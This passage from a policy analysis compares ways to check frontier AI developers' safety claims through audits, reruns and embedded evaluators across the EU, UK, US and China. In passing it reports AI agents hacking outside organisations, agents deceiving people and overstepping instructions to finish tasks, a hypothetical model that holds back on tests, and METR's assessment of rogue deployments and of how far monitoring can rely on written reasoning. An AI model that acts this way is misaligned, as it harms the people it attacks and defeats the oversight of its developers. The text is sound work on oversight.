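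The strength of the objection depends on what the auditor is supposed to judge. Nobody has a standard for deciding whether 25% is the right threshold on a hacking test, or whether the 60 tasks are a good measure of danger. But an auditor can check without any outside standard whether a developer followed its own published framework, counted all its runs and reported them accurately. METR already did work of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required little more than this, an audit of each developer against its own protocol. A vague protocol would give the auditor little to check, which is why SB 1047 would have required protocols to be objective and specific.

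Auditors are in short supply, since the same few organisations carry out most of the serious outside work. But firms have little reason to train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. Gujarat had 42 pollution audit firms because the state had required audits for over a decade. Gujarat also shows that a mandate can create plenty of auditors who do poor work, at least when their clients choose and pay them.

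California will write criteria and open a registry of auditors, which developers can choose to use. Illinois has instead required audits first and left the market to supply the auditors. It will need them in 2028, a year before California starts registering any.

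## Which governments can test an AI model themselves?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has the legal power to test a developer's model whether or not the developer agrees. Britain and the United States have government bodies that test models with the developers' consent, and Chinese officials have questioned chatbots before their public release. California and Illinois leave it to private auditors to check developers.

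### From documents to tests in the European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's cut-off. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and has had three powers to do so since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate.

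According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can start by demanding the technical documentation that the Act makes companies keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. It could use this power to get the imaginary developer's test plan, logs and transcripts.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can test a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

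The imaginary developer's hacking test fits the first ground well, because only new runs could show whether the model would have solved the 12 tasks lost to crashes. The second ground is more useful against a model that holds back, because such a model's records would look complete and the second ground does not depend on gaps in them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the EU market. Christoph notes that the Commission can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

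The European Commission can demand far more access than outside testers usually get. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and everything the company's employees can access. The company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to stop logging the testers' activity, which would help keep secret test questions hidden from the company.

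The Commission may hire independent experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company whose model is being tested can object to an expert but can't veto one, whereas OpenAI chose who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

The Commission can appoint experts from its 60-member scientific panel without a public call for applicants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert about a dangerous model, and an alert can prompt an investigation. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, but the AI Office can refuse.

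The European Commission's list of members shows how small this field is. It includes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Both organisations have recently tested OpenAI's models by agreement with the company. The 12-month rule does not automatically bar people like them from testing an OpenAI model for the Commission, but OpenAI would have grounds to object.

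A company that refuses documents or access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whether intentional or negligent, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission could therefore fine a developer that carelessly counted crashed runs as failures and then supplied the score.

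The maximum fine for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, far more than the $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But if a company thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the maximum fine will deter it only if it stands to gain less than 0.6% of its annual turnover, or about two days' sales.

### How far has the Commission used these powers?

So far the EU's AI Office has asked for documents. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes this step as preliminary to any formal investigation.

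Most of these letters were probably about copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes a separate set of safety questions for selected developers of the most advanced models. These covered protection against theft, the monitoring of released models, the access developers give outside evaluators, and what developers do about those evaluators' recommendations. A process auditor would ask the last two questions early, because the answers show whether outside testing has any effect.

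Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The formal requests matter legally because the power to test for compliance depends on what the Commission gathers under Article 91, and voluntary documents may not count. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

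There is no public sign yet that the Commission has tested a model under Article 92. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September 10, but it got access through negotiation. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that approved partners had had access to the model since June, and that ENISA had earlier received access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

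Lawyers also disagree about whether the powers reach models that a company has not released. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says a company's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, concerned with placing things on the market, and that there is no clear consensus about models still in testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say the Act also exempts research and testing before release. If they are right, the Commission could test a public version of Astra but not the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

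Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, and *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar figure for staff who work on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These numbers are well below the hundreds of public staff that Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need if AI is as risky as aviation.

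More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that access is necessary but that companies still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena wants a public list of such choices, so that companies would have to disclose what they decided but could still decide as they saw fit. If the imaginary developer had to publish its reasons for choosing a 25% threshold, for example, others could at least dispute them.

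### When does European law require an outsider to run tests?

Article 92 lets the Commission run tests but does not require it to. Two other European documents do require outsiders to test models, though both leave large gaps.

Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and in May Christoph named Meta as the most prominent company that had not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the code's requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The evaluators must run tests, so reviewing the company's paperwork would not be enough. The requirement covers each systemic risk the company has to assess, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

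The Code allows two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

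The exception for similar models could undermine the rule, because the company relies partly on its own benchmark scores to show that the new model is no more dangerous. If the imaginary developer's crashed tool made its new model look no better at hacking than the old one, the faulty score could exempt the model from the outside test that might have exposed the fault. The exception for failed searches for an evaluator is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company little reason to help train more.

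Annex VII of the AI Act sets out how a certifier, which the Act calls a notified body, approves some high-risk AI systems. The certifier examines the company's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and can ask for more evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking.

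Even this duty might not have exposed PIP's breast implants, because it applies only when the certifier is dissatisfied, and a company with convincing false records might satisfy the certifier.

Annex VII also applies to few systems, mainly biometric ones, such as facial recognition, whose makers have not fully followed the official European standards. Makers of most other high-risk systems, including tools for screening job applicants, assess their own systems. General-purpose models fall under separate rules that the AI Office enforces, so no certifier has to repeat a language model's hacking test.

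### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested more of the leading models than the EU has, although they need the developers' permission to test a model before release. Britain set up its institute in 2023. CAISI is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

Developers have given the two bodies more than ordinary access. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the British institute versions of its models that did not refuse requests, unpublished details of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of its misuse monitor. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine them with another trick to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed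 the flaws within one business day. Developers have reason to cooperate with such tests because they get free help with security and face no penalty for what the testers find.

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Very few of these evaluations have led to a detailed public report.

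Both bodies mostly run independent tests rather than check the developers' figures. In December 2024 they published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, which they had tested before its release. On 40 public hacking tasks, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. This was useful evidence about progress, but readers could not use it to check the scores in OpenAI's own report, because OpenAI had used different tasks.

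The British institute has since published results for other named models. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders. Its broader December 2025 report on trends drew on tests of more than 30 models but did not name most of them, so outsiders could not compare the results with developers' claims.

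CAISI does not need permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 it published a report comparing several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models from their weights and found that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek could not have blocked or edited the report. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, so readers have some reason to want another body to repeat the tests.

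Voluntary testing works best when the tester and the developer both want to find problems. It is a weaker check on a developer that wants a low hacking score, because the developer could withhold the model, offer only a few days of access or supply a different checkpoint from the one it plans to release. The institutes might still find a problem, but neither could fine the company for it.

### China's questions for chatbots

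Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file it with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

The company tests its own chatbot first, following a technical document from February 2024 that became the basis for a national standard in November 2025. It must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including content that undermines the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must then put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

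Officials then check the result themselves. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were putting batches of questions to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and reviewing training data and safety procedures. An employee of one Hangzhou company said a team had come to its office and worked in a conference room. The company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, asked its peers what might have gone wrong, and passed months later. Officials may work differently now, more than two years after that report, but the filing requirement and the thresholds remain.

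The Chinese process therefore combines an audit with an independent test, and a company cannot legally launch without passing. It also uses far larger samples than most hacking tests. If a chatbot's true rate of acceptable answers is 90%, a test of 1,000 questions will usually measure it to within about two percentage points, compared with about ten for the imaginary developer's 60 tasks.

Governments can test a chatbot's answers more easily than its dangerous abilities. Asking a question takes seconds, and officials decide which answers are acceptable. A hacking task can take hours, and a model may fail it only because the scaffold was poor. The tests mostly cover what a model will say, and political content is prominent among the risks. A company can train its model to refuse sensitive questions without changing what the model knows, so a pass shows little about whether the model could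 help someone attack a computer network.

### The White House accord

The United States has taken a voluntary approach at federal level. On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines that the White House published in December:

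| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check on compliance |

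The companies must hire their auditors by the end of the year, but the timetable does not set a date for finishing the audits or list what the auditors must examine. An auditor could meet the timetable's requirements by reviewing how a company organises its safety work, which would be close to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, or by tracing each reported score back to the logs. The timetable does not cover rerunning tests, access to models or publishing the findings.

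The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies will hire auditors a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due. At first, the auditors may have little to audit against. An auditor hired early could still be useful by pointing out weak standards before the company adopts them. But if the auditor helped write the standards and then checked compliance with them, it would be auditing its own work, which California's new law for registered auditors forbids.

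Each company will probably choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. The accord has no penalty for hiring a lenient auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models, are not among the six companies. The accord could still be useful if the first auditors publish what they were allowed to see, since Illinois will need experienced auditors in 2028.

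### Proposals for a federal system

A Senate bill that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on September 24 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation that lasted a year could cost a company about $91 million, so it would have a strong reason to correct a false report quickly once the board had found it.

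The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Charnock and colleagues explain that working inside a company might help because outside testers usually reach a model over the internet, so they cannot see how the company monitors its own agents or what those agents have permission to do. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

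Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and keep editorial control, letting the company remove only sensitive information. They also want evaluators to take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, if that fails, to the government. These terms would address some of the complaints about METR's earlier reviews, but not the worry that evaluators will grow too close to the staff they work beside.

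In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach, a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

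Such a body could hire technical staff at industry salaries and run the same tests on every company's models, which would make results easier to compare than they are now. But the companies it tests would also fund it and probably help write its standards. A government agency oversees the stockbrokers' body, and the law makes membership compulsory. Without such oversight or compulsory membership, an AI version would depend on companies' willingness to accept a bad result.

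Under Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* published on October 16, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

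In Europe, by contrast, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without going to court first if it has initial evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious harm. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from a regulator that misreads a test, which is a real danger when an evaluator's scaffold can change a score by tens of points. But it may be very hard to prove from a benchmark score, even a correct one, that a catastrophe is imminent. If an evaluator found that the imaginary developer's model was well over the 25% threshold, a government that needs a court's approval might still be unable to stop its release.

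Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were standards for measurement, ways to tell the right people about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the check finds. The voluntary accord is the only American proposal with dates, and its published timetable does not include a duty to fix anything.

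## Which claims should be audited, and which retested?

A duty to fix problems helps only if somebody finds them, and audits and reruns reveal different problems. A regulator with a small staff cannot use both methods on every result, so it has to choose the method that suits each claim.

| The developer's claim | Method that can settle it | What the other method adds |
|---|---|---|
| The number is accurate | Rerun | An audit can explain why two numbers differ |
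| Staff ran the test as they described | Process audit | A rerun can hint that the description is wrong |
| The report leaves nothing out | Process audit, with an outside source such as cloud bills | Very little |
| The model's ability is below a threshold | Independent test, which can disprove the claim but only support it | An audit can show how hard the developer tried |
| A safeguard holds | Independent test of the version in use | An audit can show what the safeguard covers |
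| Staff followed the company's own rules | Process audit | Very little |

The surest way to check a reported number is to produce it again. Rescoring the saved transcripts comes first, followed by a replication if the original runs were faulty. The Frontier Model Forum says replication often exposes mistakes in the original set-up, hidden biases in scoring, and models whose results change with small changes to the prompt. An audit can show that a number is wrong, for instance if the logs record 11 solved tasks and the report lists 12, but it cannot prove that a number is right, because a test can go wrong without leaving a trace in the logs.

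The evidence of whether staff ran the test as described is in the records. A checker who follows the published description and gets a very different score has reason to doubt the description, but will usually need the logs to find out what was wrong with it.

Omissions are even harder to find by rerunning tests. If the developer ran five sets of tasks and published only the lowest score, the score on a sixth set would probably look consistent with it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that auditors look for withheld information by drawing random samples of logs, comparing what a company says in public and in private, accounting for its computing use, and offering rewards to whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

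An independent test that finds an ability can disprove the claim that a model lacks it. A low score supports the claim only to the extent that the checker elicited the model's abilities well. Sometimes there is no test to repeat. *Going in blind*, from the AI publication Transformer, describes how Anthropic's hacking tests had become too easy to track further progress by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had also roughly reached the scores that Anthropic used to rule out the next level of ability in AI research, so the company turned to its survey of 16 employees. A regulator could audit that survey, as METR did, but would have to build its own test to check the survey's conclusion.

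To find out whether a safeguard works, someone has to try to get past it on the version that people will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and complains that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. An audit cannot replace such a test, but it can show which of a company's systems the safeguard covers and whether anyone reads the alerts.

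Records and interviews can establish whether staff followed the company's rules, which rerunning the tests would not show. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) calls this a compliance review and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which asks whether the rules are good enough. The yearly audits in Illinois will check compliance with the law's requirements, so a developer could pass one even with a badly chosen threshold.

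### Choosing what to retest

When risks are high and resources allow, assessors may rerun a whole set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum says they more often concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, but suggests adding independent tests for a model near one.

These are sensible rules, but a regulator would have to define "close". One option is to retest any score whose 95% interval includes the threshold. If a model solves 8 of the 60 hacking tasks, the interval ends at about 24%, just under the 25% threshold. If it solves 9, the interval ends at about 26%. A score of 15 meets the threshold, so the regulator would retest scores from 9 to 14. With 240 tasks, the range would be narrower in percentage terms, from 47 solved tasks (about 20%) to 59.

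The interval covers only chance, however, so a regulator that doubts the developer's scaffold has reason to retest much lower scores too.

A dishonest developer that knew this rule could aim for 7 solved tasks, so the regulator should also retest some randomly chosen results. It should retest any result in which an audit finds a fault, such as crashed runs, missing logs or a scoring rule that changed after staff saw the results.

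### What do the two checks show about the 12 out of 60?

The imaginary developer's result qualifies for a rerun because it is close to the threshold and because it determines whether the model gets stronger safeguards. With the crashing tool repaired, the model solves 17 of the 60 tasks, or 28%.

Neither the rerun nor the audit is conclusive by itself. Chance could easily produce a gap of five tasks, and the audited score is 12 out of 48, exactly on the threshold. But when the regulator compares the two sets of logs, it finds that all five newly solved tasks are among the 12 where the tool had crashed. The audit therefore explains why the rerun's score was higher, and the rerun provides the results lost in the crashes. By the developer's own rule, the model needs stronger safeguards, although the interval around the rerun's score of 17 out of 60 is about 19% to 41%, which still includes the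 threshold.

If the regulator audits first, it can rerun only the 12 crashed tasks, at a fifth of the cost of a full rerun. The regulator should not give the model a second try at the 36 tasks it failed without a crash. A model with a 25% chance of solving each task would solve about nine of those on the second try, raising its score without any change in its ability. The EU's AI Act also usually puts document review before testing.

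Neither check shows whether the 60 tasks measure real danger. Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum says a reviewer can ask whether these exercises test offensive ability or only puzzle-solving, ideally while the developer can still change the test. The reviewer's answer would be an expert opinion. The regulator could get better evidence by checking whether the models that do well on the 60 tasks also do well on a more realistic test, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. Even that would leave some doubt, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

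### Four levels of audit

Most proposals for checking developers combine audits with tests. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level and confidence | Duration | Access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
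| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal information; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed logs; the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
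| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams with full access; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor mainly runs its own tests on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described, and checks whether release decisions followed the written rules. An AAL-2 auditor would be much more likely to discover the imaginary developer's crashed runs, because an AAL-1 auditor might never see the logs.

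Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that the best-known product is safe but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best existing practice and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The AAL-1 estimate may be too low for some work, since computing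 alone cost about $400,000 in the six-day investigation at OpenAI.

The scale lets a regulator say how thorough an audit was, which a phrase like "independently audited" does not. But its lists of what each level can catch are predictions, and long access does not guarantee that auditors will find problems, as the FDA's many visits to Cetero showed. A regulator could test the scale by giving auditors records with known errors and counting how many they find.

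### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It was the broadest attempt so far to combine tests with a review of private information. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

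The tests contributed most to the assessment of means. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure. METR found that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR also drew on what the companies said about how they used agents.

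In judging agents' motives, METR gave little weight to benchmarks or staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It relied more on incidents, including ones reported publicly, ones companies disclosed privately, and ones in which agents cheated on METR's own tasks. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

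Opportunity depends on a company's safeguards, which outsiders cannot see, so METR needed private information to assess it. That information also helped establish whether the models need to write out their reasoning, which tests alone could not settle. METR learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also measured how the models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. This evidence supported METR's view that people could probably monitor the models by reading their reasoning.

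Some of the private information was taken on trust. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and an outside test could hardly confirm this. Training can also affect reasoning by accident. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a technical error caused rewards to depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

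METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected one from a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop in the following months. METR says the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

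The report is less useful for holding a particular company to account, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. A regulator could not use it to work out which had the weakest safeguards.

### Working inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outsiders access close to an employee's, usually at the developer's offices. Evaluators can audit records and run tests in the same job, so they can follow up a suspicious log entry with a test the next day. Charnock and colleagues, in a September 2026 paper from GovAI, a research organisation, identify seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make.

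| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's internal AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; the models' alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | From internal systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
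| When should they assess? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or without notice | Continuously, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, information security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| What should they publish? | Nothing, a notice that they did the work, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
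| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or the government | The senior employee, then the board; later, the government as a last resort |

The recommendation to stay continuously is the most demanding. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies change their internal systems so quickly that a single review soon goes out of date. They note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and that US bank supervisors keep staff inside the largest banks. They accept periodic reviews, with no fixed end date, as a stopgap where there are too few evaluators.

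Other supporters emphasise that embedded evaluators can see a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Models also change during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's mentions of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage.

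Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise the work around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. In a companion piece, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model tries to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
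- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect reasoning that pointed to it.

Evaluators would need training records to check the claim about rewards, transcripts to check the claim about internal use, and tests to check the other two. Apollo's approach therefore sorts claims much as the table of methods does.

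The two pilots fell well short of these recommendations. METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, but it was done only once, with a tentative plan for another. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's published account does not mention any test of how staff handled alerts, or a formal way to escalate a problem that Anthropic declined to fix.

At OpenAI, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They also studied one past incident, so their work is little evidence of how well embedded evaluators would prevent another. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested the limits on what internal agents can reach.

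Both companies have since gone further. On October 15 Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

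### Objections to combining the methods

Combining audits and tests costs more than either alone, and continuous work costs the most. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six now at Anthropic. Six people would cost about $1.1 million a year before overheads, at the average engineer's salary that Stein and colleagues used. Teams of that size at all six companies that signed the White House accord would need 36 people, as many as the EU AI Office has in its evaluation unit. Evaluators who move into a company also have less time for other tests.

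Charnock and colleagues reply that standard contracts and a liaison at each company would reduce the burden, and that incidents are expensive too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That cost is a good argument for embedded evaluators only if they would have prevented the attack, which nobody can know. An audit can also make testing cheaper by showing which results need a rerun, as with the 12 crashed tasks.

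Developers also worry that a thorough check before release could delay a product. Embedded evaluators can do much of their work earlier, because they can test saved checkpoints while training continues. They also don't have to negotiate access and learn the company's systems again for every model. A serious finding could still delay a release, but checks are meant to allow for that.

Leaks are a more serious concern. Evaluators inside a company may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work. But working on site avoids giving sensitive access over the internet, where a thief stole METR's key to a developer's models. Companies can require evaluators to use company laptops, forbid them to take copies away, and bar them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators under such restrictions could be less of a risk than employees,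 who may be free to move straight to a rival.

Evaluators' notes could also end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A contract can require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand and ask the court for confidentiality, but Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk.

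The hardest objection is that evaluators may come to depend on the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and forbidding payments that depend on the result. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the developer only at AAL-3, so evaluators at the two lower levels could still take the developer's money.

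These rules cover financial ties and friendships, but evaluators also depend on the company to invite them back. Only a legal right of access, like the European Commission's, would remove that pressure.

Even independent evaluators with good access may produce little that outsiders can use, a concern that the think tank Brookings put in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In METR's high-access assessment at Anthropic in October, for example, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations anyway. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A regulator could therefore ask embedded evaluators to include in each report some tests that others can rerun on released models.
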